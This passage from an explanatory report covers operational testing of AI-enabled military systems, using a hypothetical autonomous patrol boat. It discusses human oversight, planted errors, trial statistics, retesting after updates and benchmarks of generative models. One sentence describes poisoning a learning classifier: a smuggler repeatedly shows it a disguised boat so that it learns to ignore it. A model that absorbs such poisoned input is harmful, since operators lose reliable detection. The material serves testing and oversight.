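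The cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 per cent and 45.1 per cent of trials. These figures probably exaggerate their distrust, because Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting correct advice. The cadet figure seems to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the advice, since the analysis covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice.

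The experiment can't show that military training made the difference, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were volunteers. The cadets are also future officers, not the junior sailors who would watch a patrol boat's screens.

The briefing also affected the cadets, who changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. An operational test can create the same difference, because test sailors know that the boat is unproven, while later crews will hear that it has passed and may question it less. The navy can check for this by giving some test crews the briefing it plans to use in service, as long as the briefing is true.

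### When operators expect someone else to step in

In service, the two sailors are the last people who can catch the boat's mistakes. During a test, they know a safety operator is also watching and will stop the boat before it hits anyone, so they may watch less closely.

*Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) found a similar effect among 42 students who inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others checked boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot marked every defect correctly for three-quarters of the session, then missed five in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects, while those working alone found 4.2, so the students working after the robot missed about twice as many.

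Both groups searched almost all of each board, took their time and said they had tried hard. The researchers suspect that students in the robot group looked without paying full attention. If so, an observer behind the sailors or a recording of where they pointed the camera might not reveal the problem.

Cymek and colleagues did not study safety operators, and a second watcher could instead make sailors more alert. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of paired human inspectors, started from the hypothesis that the first inspector would not slacken, because the second could see the quality of the work. Sailors who think the safety operator is marking their performance may likewise be more alert than they would be on an ordinary night. Whether sailors slacken or become more alert, the test would measure a level of watchfulness that the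 navy won't get in service.

The safety operator may relax too, assuming the automatic limiter will act. Suppose the limiter misses one danger in 100 and an alert operator misses one in 10. If their failures are unrelated, one danger in 1,000 gets past both. If the operator trusts the limiter and misses half of all dangers, one in 200 gets past both. The safety review should not multiply the limiter's miss rate by the alert operator's without evidence that the operator stays alert.

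The team can reduce the effect on the sailors by keeping the safety operator out of their sight and hearing. The sailors should know that the safety operator will act only to prevent harm, not to correct a wrong label or recover a lost suspect. The team shouldn't tell them that no protection exists, because a sailor who believed this might take a drastic step to avoid an accident that the safety operator is already preventing.

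### Planting errors with no live consequence

Testers can plant errors to learn whether sailors notice the boat's mistakes. Waiting for real mistakes would be slow, and some of them would be dangerous. Airports already do something similar. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe systems, required in many countries, that insert pictures of bombs, guns and knives into X-ray images of real luggage.

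On the patrol boat, the team could change what the sailors' screen shows while the boat's own software keeps the original data. A fishing boat might appear as a ferry, or the mark around a distant dinghy might vanish. The patrol boat still avoids the dinghy, so a sailor who misses the planted error puts nobody at risk. If a sailor notices the error and orders a change of course, the system records the order without sending it. For larger errors, one of the four boats on the screens could be a simulation.

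Planting errors to measure how watchful people are can change how watchful they are. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in only a tenth of 250 displays. People tend to miss rare targets, but adding 50 trials with feedback, all or half of which contained a T, made the students better at finding the rare Ts in the original displays. Later experiments suggested that the added trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that the benefit was largely limited to targets that looked like the planted ones.

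In the version where every extra trial contained a target, the share of displays with a T rose from 10 to 25 per cent. If the patrol boat makes one visible error in 50 labels and the testers plant four more, the boat will seem five times as unreliable to the sailors as it really is. They would probably catch more errors than crews in service would, especially errors like the planted ones.

The navy should therefore plant few errors and vary them. It can also copy the circuit-board experiment and let a crew work for hours with a system that seems reliable before the first planted error appears. That first error is the most informative because the crew has had no warning. Once they have caught it, they will be looking for the next. The errors must also look real, because catching an obvious fake doesn't show that a sailor would catch a real mistake. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some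 planted threats in luggage had visible flaws.

The sailors should agree beforehand to a test that includes some false information, without learning when or where it will appear. The test team can also use these planted errors to measure how the safety staff affect the crews. It can randomly assign crews to work with the safety operator in the room or out of sight, plant the same errors for both groups, and compare how many each group catches. If the crews with the safety operator in the room miss more errors, the navy should use the other group's results to judge the boat and its sailors.

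## How many live trials are enough

A night trial at sea with ordinary sailors, safety staff and opponents who choose their own tactics is expensive, so the navy may be able to run only a few. The number it needs depends mainly on how rare a failure it wants to rule out and how much the trials differ from one another.

### Trials without a failure

In the simplest plan, the navy runs a fixed number of trials and passes the patrol boat only if it never fails. If the boat succeeds in a share *p* of encounters, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. A boat that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has about a 4.7 per cent chance (0.9²⁹) of completing 29 trials without a failure, and a worse boat has a smaller chance. After 29 successes in a row, the navy can therefore have 95 per cent confidence that the success rate exceeds 90 per cent.

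For any other target *p*₀, the navy needs the smallest *n* for which *p*₀ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*₀.

| Success rate to exceed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the permitted failure rate, so a rate ten times smaller requires ten times as many trials.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a boat with a true success rate of 90 per cent or lower would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular boat's success rate is above 90 per cent, which also depends on how good the boat was thought likely to be before the test.

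The plan is hard on good boats. One that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has only a 23 per cent chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure. The navy can improve the odds by running more trials and permitting a few failures, still with 95 per cent confidence that the rate exceeds 90 per cent:

| Failures permitted | Trials | Chance that a 95% boat passes | Chance that a 99% boat passes |
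|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

A test's power is the chance that a good system will pass it. According to DOT&E's *STAT Guidance 3.0*, decision makers can use power and confidence to weigh the cost of testing against the certainty it provides.

Power depends on the boat's true reliability, which nobody knows when planning the test. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) suggests averaging the chance of passing over the planners' beliefs about that reliability. If they think the boat is equally likely to succeed in 95 per cent or 99 per cent of trials, it has about a 49 per cent chance of passing the 29-trial test and a 69 per cent chance of passing the 61-trial one. The method keeps the beliefs used to plan the test separate from those used to judge the results, so an optimistic planner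 may choose too small a test but does not lower the pass mark.

### Rare and dangerous failures

Suppose the navy will accept at most one collision in 10,000 patrols. It would need 29,956 patrols without a collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that the boats meet this limit. Four boats each making one patrol a night would take more than 20 years to complete them, and the developer would have replaced the software long before then.

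Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that testers would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show how rarely the cars kill or injure people, and for some comparisons hundreds of billions. Even under aggressive assumptions, existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

Military testers often have far fewer trials than that. *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016) describes tests of how well US Navy ships defend themselves against cruise missiles. Cost and safety limited the testers to four live events. Four successes out of four would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate exceeds 47 per cent. The Navy instead used the live events to check a simulation.

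Testers can manage with fewer trials if they split a rare accident into less rare events. If a dangerous approach occurs on one patrol in a hundred, and the limiter fails in fewer than one in a hundred of those approaches, collisions happen on fewer than one patrol in 10,000. The navy can stage dangerous approaches with remotely controlled targets, and 299 approaches without a failure would show that the limiter works more than 99 per cent of the time. This would take a lot of sea time, but it is feasible. The main weakness is that the staged approaches may not resemble those in service. A limiter that handles 299 dinghies in daylight may still miss one in fog.

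### Trials on the same day

All these figures assume independent trials, but failures tend to cluster within an evening, when every encounter shares the same glare, waves and sailors.

Let σ² be the variance of a single trial's result, and let ρ be the correlation between two trials on the same day. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The sum of *m* results from one day has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the pairs of trials. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the day's average:

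(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The part outside the square brackets is the variance for independent trials. Testers therefore divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ to find the equivalent number of independent trials. If the navy runs ten trials a day for six days, and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 60 trials provide as much evidence as 60/2.8 ≈ 21 independent trials.

| How the navy spreads 60 trials | Correction | Equivalent independent trials |
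|---|---|---|
| 6 days of 10 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 12 days of 5 | 1.8 | 33 |
| 20 days of 3 | 1.4 | 43 |
| 60 days of 1 | 1.0 | 60 |

With this value of ρ, a single day counts as at most 1/ρ = 5 independent trials, however many encounters the crews fit into it. If all 60 trials succeed, the navy might think it has shown a success rate above 95 per cent, but those trials are equivalent to only about 21 independent ones, which support a rate of about 87 per cent. The 87 per cent figure is rough because the correction is for the variance of an average, and the chance of seeing no failures also depends on how failures cluster.

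The navy has to estimate ρ from earlier tests or choose a cautious value, because a test with no failures provides no data on how failures cluster. Trials with the same target boat or in the same bay can also be correlated, just as trials on the same day can.

### Using earlier results

The patrol boat has already completed many developmental trials by the time of the operational test, and Bayesian methods let testers use those results as evidence too. Testers express their beliefs about the success rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with each new result.

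If the testers start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then after *n* trials without a failure the probability that the rate exceeds 90 per cent is 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. This probability reaches 95 per cent after 28 trials. If the boat has also completed 40 developmental trials without a failure, the testers might count each as a full trial, or as a fraction of one because the conditions were easier.

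| Weight of each earlier trial | New clean trials needed | Chance that a boat with a true success rate of 80% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 0.2% |
| ¼ | 18 | 1.8% |
| ½ | 8 | 17% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last column shows the danger of relying on the 40 trials. If they took place in calm daylight, they may be weak evidence of how a boat performs in real use. A boat that succeeds only 80 per cent of the time in real use passes more easily as testers rely more on those trials.

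DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods* therefore advises testers to weight earlier data by its relevance, check how much the answer changes under other priors, and avoid priors so strong that the operational test results would barely change the estimate. Giving the earlier data full weight in the table above would break the last rule. The guidance also suggests using earlier results to choose the conditions for the new trials. This is safer because a mistaken belief then wastes a trial instead of counting as evidence.

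The choice of weight remains a judgement. *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (Krometis, Provost and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of combining test phases and measures how their assumptions affect the results. It finds combining phases promising, but stresses that the assumptions must be careful and justifiable. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reports broader research, sponsored by the operational test office, with methods to combine contractor, developmental, live-fire, simulated and operational results.

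A more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, requires the assessor to state only a limited belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is acceptable. It then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), high prior confidence could shorten the distance an autonomous vehicle must drive without failure enough to make it feasible. But that confidence needs its own evidence, and the usual source, an engineer's understanding of the design, is weak for a learned component.

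The conservative approach can also allow for doubt about whether trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. In the extreme case, the first trial determines all the rest, so a thousand clean trials provide no more evidence than one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, for failure-free testing, the most cautious treatment of such doubts can give nearly the same confidence as assuming independence. This result depends on what the assessor already believes, however, and the navy has good reason to expect correlation between trials on the same evening.

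### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Testers can often tell that a boat is very good or very bad before they finish a fixed number of trials. In a sequential test, they check the score after every trial and stop once it crosses a limit they set beforehand.

Suppose the navy wants to accept a boat that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and reject one that succeeds 80 per cent. A success is 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19 times as likely for the good boat, while a failure is four times as likely for the bad one. On a logarithmic scale, one failure therefore cancels about eight successes. The testers can start at zero, add 1 for each success and subtract 8 for each failure. They pass the boat at +18 and reject it at −18 or below.

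| Plan | Average trials, 95% boat | Average trials, 80% boat | 95% boat passes | 80% boat passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 50 trials, up to 5 failures | 50 | 50 | 96% | 5% |
| Sequential | 31 | 24 | 97% | 4% |

The savings are averages. Results for a boat of middling quality can stay between the limits for more than 50 trials, so the navy should set a maximum number of trials and decide in advance what happens if the test reaches it.

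Without a preset limit on the number of trials, a team could keep testing until a boat succeeded 29 times in a row. Any boat with some chance of success would eventually pass this way, and one that succeeds in 90 per cent of trials would take about 200 trials on average.

Sequential tests assume independent trials and a steady success rate. Both assumptions fail if the navy runs the easy conditions first, because a boat could reach +18 in two sunny days. The testers should mix the conditions from the start and require a minimum number of days and nights before declaring a pass.

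Testers can also base the decision on cost. *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory* (Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed, 2024) proposes a system called Dynamo that updates what testers know after each result and helps them judge what further testing would add. Another night at sea may not be worth its price if it is unlikely to change the decision about fielding the patrol boat. To use this method, someone would have to put a figure on the harm of fielding a boat that later hits a fisherman, and the answer could depend heavily on that figure.

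### Searching for failures

Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare faults, so testers can search for them deliberately in simulation. If the simulated boat narrowly misses a turning dinghy, they can make the dinghy turn later, then add darkness, then a wave, keeping the changes that bring the boat closer to a collision. Such a search might find in a hundred runs a fault that random patrols would take years to reveal.

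Searching for failures works best if near misses lie close to them, so that small changes to a near miss can lead the search to a failure. A learned classifier's failures can be isolated, so an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence that the classifier has no dangerous faults.

A search that finds failures does not give a failure rate either. If testers find 30 collisions in 100 runs that they chose for being dangerous, they cannot conclude that the boat will collide in 30 per cent of encounters. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) therefore separates falsification, which looks for individual failures, from estimating the probability of failure.

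Importance sampling connects the two. Testers still choose dangerous situations more often than they occur in service, but give each result a weight:

weight = chance of the situation in service / chance of choosing it in the test.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

For example, a dinghy might make a sudden close turn at night in 1 per cent of real encounters. The testers run 1,000 simulated encounters and include this turn in half of them. Each run with the turn has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each run without it has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

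| Situation | Runs | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden close turn at night | 500 | 100 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| Everything else | 500 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The raw failure rate is 101 out of 1,000, or 10.1 per cent. The corrected rate is (2.00 + 1.98)/1,000, or about 0.4 per cent. Kruse (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, applied a more elaborate version of this correction to a simulated system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

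The table also shows that the correction can be fragile. The one ordinary failure counts as much as 99 of the others, and without it the estimate would halve. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies language models, calls the general problem under-coverage. If testers seldom choose a kind of failure that is fairly common in use, its weight becomes very large, and the estimate can vary widely or collapse.

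Weighting the results cannot correct for a situation that testers never choose. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) formally requires that the sampling be able to reach every situation that can both occur and cause a failure. Testers should therefore include some ordinary runs in every search, even though most of them will be uneventful.

Testers also need to know how likely they were to choose each run, which is hard to calculate when the search adjusts after every near miss. They can search freely first, then fix the probability of choosing each situation and draw a new set of runs for the estimate. As with any simulated rate, they still need to correct the estimate against live trials.

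### Matching the expected mix of missions

Live tests often have the opposite bias, with too many easy trials. CHANCE's *Informing the Warfighter* gives the example of a helicopter-borne laser for finding sea mines. The laser performed acceptably in developmental tests in clear water off Florida. The US Navy then chose murkier water, similar to that in the Persian Gulf, for the operational test, and performance fell.

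If testers have some results from each kind of condition, they can weight those results by the share of missions expected under each condition, as with the classifier's day and night scores. The system's mission profile is the natural source for those shares.

Suppose the navy runs 60 trials of the patrol boat, ten on each of four days and two nights. It expects half of all encounters in service to happen at night.

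| Conditions | Trials | Successes | Success rate | Share in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 40 | 38 | 95% | 50% |
| Night | 20 | 14 | 70% | 50% |

The plain average is 52 out of 60, or 87 per cent. If we treat the trials as independent, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 78 to 95 per cent. If the navy requires 75 per cent, the boat appears to pass.

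With the right mix, the estimate falls to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5 per cent. Its variance is the sum, over day and night, of the squared share times the variance of that success rate:

0.5² × (0.95 × 0.05)/40 + 0.5² × (0.70 × 0.30)/20 ≈ 0.0029.

If the trials were independent, the standard error would be the square root of the variance, 5.4 points. But each outing had ten trials, and if the correlation between trials in the same outing (ρ) is 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the standard error rises to 9.0 points. The range is then roughly 65 to 100 per cent, which is too wide for the navy to tell whether the boat meets its requirement. Even that range is approximate, because there are only two nights of data.

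The navy could have learned more from the same number of trials by spreading them over more outings. Three trials on each of six day outings and fourteen night outings would have cut the standard error to about 5.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the night results and the small number of outings. The expected range would still have been about 72 to 93 per cent, so the navy would have needed more nights to settle the question. Twenty outings also cost more than six, and a planner who counts only trials will overlook the reduction in uncertainty that the extra money buys.

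The mix is uncertain. If smugglers respond to the boat by making four-fifths of their trips at night, the estimate drops to 75 per cent, equal to the requirement. Reweighting also can't show how the system performs in conditions that had no trials. If a fifth of encounters in service happen in conditions that the range's restrictions keep from being tested, the 82.5 per cent applies only to the rest, and the overall success rate could be anywhere from 66 to 86 per cent before allowing for chance.

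### Choosing a method

Most tests will need several of these methods, because the navy has more than one question about the boat.

| Question | Method | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the boat succeed more than 90% of the time? | Fixed number of live trials, spread over many days | Assurance against dangerous failures that are much rarer |
| Can earlier results shorten the test? | Bayesian analysis with a stated weight for each source | Evidence about users and conditions that the earlier trials left out |
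| Is the boat clearly good or clearly bad? | Sequential test with limits set in advance | A precise success rate, or much detail about each condition |
| How might the boat fail? | Deliberate search, mostly in simulation | A failure rate, or proof that no other faults exist |
| How often will a rare failure happen? | Importance sampling in a validated simulation | Failures in situations that the testers never sample or the simulation omits |
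| How well will the boat do in service? | Results reweighted to the expected mix of missions | Results for untested conditions, or for a mix that opponents later change |

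## Retesting systems that change after the test

An operational test evaluates one version of a system under the conditions at the time. Afterwards, the developer may retrain the model, the system may keep learning in service, or conditions may change while the system stays the same. Each kind of change invalidates different results, so the navy doesn't always have to repeat the whole test.

### Which results survive a change

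| Change | Patrol boat example | Results that still hold | Results that no longer hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer retrains or updates the model | New classifier, trained with extra winter images | Hull, engine and radio trials; checks of the limiter itself | Classifier's success rates; how often the limiter acts; how many errors the sailors catch |
| System learns in use | Each boat adjusts its classifier to the vessels it meets | The same trials of fixed parts | Success rates, which described only the starting model |
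| World changes, system stays fixed | Smugglers move to the night; fishermen buy a new type of boat | Success rate in each condition tested | Overall success rate; any forecast for the new type of boat |

The effects of retraining are hard to limit to one function. A programmer who edits the engine control code can often show that collision avoidance never uses the edited code. But retraining can change every parameter in a model, so a classifier retrained on extra winter images may get worse at spotting dinghies in summer.

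Most current models do not learn by themselves in the field, according to the National Academies committee. It also warned that new data corrupted by an opponent can make a model much worse. A smuggler might sail a disguised boat past the patrol boat every day until the classifier learned to ignore it. If the classifier learns during the test, testers can't pool the results, as with the X-62A's changing software. The Department of Defense's AI test manual, 5000.101, therefore requires test plans to specify when and how often models train, including during test events. For the patrol boat, the navy could switch off learning at sea, send the recordings ashore and have the developer issue a new version. The boats would adapt more slowly, but all four would run the same software.

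If the system is the same and only the conditions of use have changed, testers can reweight the old results to match a new mix of day and night. They need new data for conditions the old tests didn't cover, such as a new type of fishing boat.

Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI system can be ready when forces deploy it and become "un-ready" later. They would make version control, continuous monitoring and a fallback part of deciding whether a system is ready.

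### Deciding how much to repeat

The Pentagon has scaled software retests to risk for decades. Under guidelines from DOT&E (2003), test agencies were to assess the risk of each new software increment and propose a matching amount of operational testing. The services could handle increments of up to moderate risk themselves. DOT&E (2010) set similar guidelines for information and business systems, and the Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) has since replaced them. But the size of a change to a learned component is a poor guide to its risk, because adding a few hundred training images can alter the component's behaviour in any situation.

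For the patrol boat, the team should first record each change precisely, including any to the training data, settings, code, sensors or onboard computer. Even moving the same model to a smaller computer counts as a change, because engineers may have to compress the model to fit. The AI manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression and to track models and data by version.

The team then reruns a fixed regression set, a collection of old tests that checks whether the change has broken anything that used to work. The boat's set might contain stored images, recorded encounters, simulated emergencies and every failure seen so far. Testers should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old classifier is right in 900 of 1,000 stored encounters and the new one in 910. The new version may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 40. If 30 of the new errors involve dinghies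 at night, the boat has become more dangerous even though its score has risen. This set also becomes less informative with reuse, so the team needs some fresh cases as well.

The team should then run the live trials that the change is most likely to affect. For a new classifier, these are night encounters in dense traffic, with ordinary sailors judging its labels. For a higher limiter setting, they are close approaches to a remotely controlled target, and for a new screen layout, they are mainly trials of how sailors use it. A few randomly chosen trials should cover everything else, in case the team has misjudged what the change affects.

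Finally, the navy should keep the old version ready. It could install the new one on a single boat first and practise switching back, since an old classifier may not work with a new camera. The AI manual's guidance is for test organisations to support returning to earlier versions or safer modes. Switching back works well for a bad update, but it won't help with a new type of fishing boat, which would be just as unfamiliar to the old version.

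### Trials needed to compare two versions

Suppose the old version succeeds in a share *p*₁ of encounters and the new one in a share *p*₂. The number of independent trials needed for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between two equally good versions to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a fall from 90 to 80 per cent,

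*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196,

or about 200 trials of each version.

| Success rate falls from 90% to | Trials of each version |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 60 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | about 680 |
| 89% | about 14,700 |

A fall in the success rate from 90 to 80 per cent doubles the number of failures, but it is easy to miss in 30 trials. A result no worse than the old version's in 30 trials is therefore very weak evidence that a new version performs as well.

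Testers can reduce the number of trials in two ways. If the old version's record is long enough to make its 90 per cent rate almost certain, about 85 trials of the new version are enough, provided that the conditions match. Testers can also run both versions on the same cases, and about 110 cases are enough if their results differ in only 14 per cent of them. This works well with recordings and simulations. No two encounters at sea are identical, but a remotely controlled target can at least repeat its course.

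### When the software changes every week

At ten encounters a day, 200 trials of a new version take 20 days. If results from the same day have a correlation of 0.2, the navy needs 560 trials over 56 days for the same precision, and a developer who issues weekly updates will have released eight more versions by then. Running the old and new versions on the same outings avoids much of this extra work, because glare and waves affect both, but the comparison still takes more than a week.

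Small losses can also add up unnoticed. Suppose each weekly version is one percentage point worse than the last. With 200 trials of each, a comparison of neighbouring versions at the 5 per cent level has only about a 6 per cent chance of showing a difference, barely more than if nothing had changed. Yet after ten weeks the boat has lost ten points. The team should therefore compare every version with the one that passed the operational test, as well as with the previous one. It should also expect two or three false alarms a year from 52 harmless weekly updates.

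Because software changes constantly, Robert Behler, a former head of the operational test office, did not expect ever to see "a single point where everything is done" and the testers take over, Federal News Network reported. He wanted developmental and operational testing to run together continuously. The AI manual likewise requires testing to keep pace with model development and calls for as much test automation as possible. That pace will probably rise, as Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September.

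Automation can run the regression set every night, but live trials still need sailors and people playing smugglers at sea. The navy could test weekly versions on recordings and in simulation, and send only the best one to the fleet each quarter. That leaves about 90 days, which is enough for 200 live trials. Urgent security repairs could go out sooner if they don't change the learned components.

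### Monitoring and drift alarms

Between updates, the navy can monitor the inputs and outputs of the boat's software. Changes in the inputs are easier to detect because detecting them doesn't require knowing the right answers. Suppose the classifier had low confidence in 10 per cent of contacts during the operational test. If nothing has changed, a week with 400 contacts would usually include between about 28 and 52 low-confidence ones. A week with 70 suggests that the boat is encountering something new. The increase can be harmless, as when a regatta fills the bay with unfamiliar yachts. The number can also stay normal during a real decline in performance, because the classifier may misidentify a well-disguised smuggler with high confidence.

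Measuring success directly requires someone to establish what happened in each encounter checked. Suppose the staff ashore investigate 60 randomly chosen encounters a month, and the boat normally succeeds in 90 per cent of encounters. An alarm set to sound at 11 or more failures in a month would sound by chance in about 3 per cent of months. If the success rate fell to 80 per cent, the alarm would have a 68 per cent chance of sounding within one month and a 90 per cent chance within two. With fewer checks, the alarm would take longer to detect the drop or would sound falsely more often.

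The encounters investigated must include some that the boat never noticed. The boat's records contain no entry for a smuggler who slipped past unseen, so a monitor that relies on them could show steady success while smugglers get better at avoiding detection. The navy can look for missed vessels with shore radar or occasional patrols by crewed boats.

### Triggers for a new operational test

The AI manual does not set a threshold for retesting. It requires the programme manager to write the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding, and requires the overall test plan to include monitoring for changes in the design or environment. A manager who would have to pay for the retest has a reason to choose criteria that are rarely met. The test agency should therefore agree to them before fielding, and they should have numbers in them. For the patrol boat, they might be these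 (all invented):

| Trigger | Immediate action | Test required |
|---|---|---|
| 11 failures among 60 investigated encounters | Sailors confirm every label | Replay the failures; new operational test if the repair changes the classifier |
| Any unplanned approach within 50 m of a vessel | Stop all four boats | Recreate the approach with a remotely controlled target |
| Retrained classifier | Keep the old version in service | Regression set, then 200 live trials |
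| New coast, or a new task such as escorting ships | None until the boats move | New operational test |

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, sets stricter rules for armed systems. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would apply to the patrol boat only if the navy added a weapon. After the initial operational test, testers must check that any change has not degraded critical safety features. They must also look for new operating states, such as searching, following or returning home. A new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

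This rule suits conventional software better than learned components. Retraining a classifier could make the boat switch from searching to following at the wrong moments without changing its list of states or the rules for moving between them. Checking only for changes to the states and rules would miss this problem, though the directive's general monitoring requirement might catch it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum requires the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so these rules may change soon.

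### Why one verdict does not fit a generative model

Generative models make retesting harder still, because they have many uses as well as frequent new versions. Suppose the navy's staff ashore use one to summarise reports, translate radio calls and suggest where to send the patrol boats, and that it does these jobs acceptably 99, 95 and 60 per cent of the time (the figures are invented). If 70 per cent of requests are for summaries, 20 per cent for translations and 10 per cent for suggestions, its overall score is 94 per cent. If the staff come to like the suggestions, and summaries and suggestions each make up 40 per cent of requests, the score drops to 83 per cent even though the model hasn't changed. A commander couldn't tell from either score that two in five suggestions are bad.

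Real error rates vary widely too. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but testers would still have to measure the error rate for each use separately.

Military benchmarks show what a detailed test might vary. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Some versions withheld between 20 and 80 per cent of the tactical information, and others added contradictory reports. The test measured separately whether a model mentioned the legal limits on an attack and whether it obeyed them. The leading closed models mostly stayed within the law, but small models meant for portable computers broke it at rates approaching 70 per cent. Compressing models by storing each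 parameter in four bits also sharply reduced their performance, so a unit that runs a compressed model on a laptop can't rely on a test of the full version. The closed models' results may be somewhat inflated, because one of the checks for memorised history worked only on open models.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations, and found critical gaps. It scored both accuracy and refusals for each type of decision. Scoring refusals separately is useful because a model should refuse to plan an unlawful attack but should explain the law to an officer trying to obey it.

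Wrong answers can be hard to spot. In an example from *SALUTE* (2026), a benchmark of eight tasks drawn from military doctrine and news, two general models chose a plausible but overgeneralised reason for delaying a survey task. A model trained on defence material chose the correct reason. On all eight tasks, it also outscored the general models it was built from. The models were small, at about eight billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest ones.

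Benchmarks like these are useful in a regression set, but none is an operational test, because they involve no staff working under time pressure and nobody bears the consequences of the model's advice. Testers should use them to rule out bad uses early, then judge each remaining use separately.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force's DASH experiments in 2025 came closer to real use by having military operators work with AI planning tools in simulated battles. Some of the tools may not have been generative models, but they did tasks that armed forces want such models to do.

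In the second experiment, seven teams had two weeks to build software that matched weapons to targets. Henley, writing for the Air Force in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the programme, gave a less favourable account in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that not all of the plans were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true, because people also make plans that don't work.

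Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems, so the results are weak evidence of how their systems would handle a new one. Henley also reports that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. If so, a result for one version could be badly out of date a day later. Testers would need about 60 independent problems for each version to confirm an improvement of that size, three times as many as the experiment had.

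In the third experiment, the best tool's plans were viable 97 per cent of the time and took under a minute, while people's plans were viable 48 per cent of the time and took about 19 minutes, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The organisers saw no hallucinations, which Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted with the subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. But the 97 per cent is for the best of several tools, and choosing the best one after seeing the results tends to overstate its performance. Henley does not give the number of plans or explain how the judges decided which were viable. The simulation also included weather only through events that people entered by hand, such as airfield closures, so the experiment can't show whether anyone had fixed the kind of weather error that the general described. The result is good evidence that AI tools can beat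 hurried staff at planning in a simplified battle, and it justifies testing them next with real weather.

### Running a model beside the staff

Testers can expose the model to real weather, reports and time pressure at low risk by running it silently. The model receives the same information as the staff and writes recommendations, but the staff do not see them and nobody acts on them. Each night, the model would suggest where to send the patrol boats, while the officers planned as usual.

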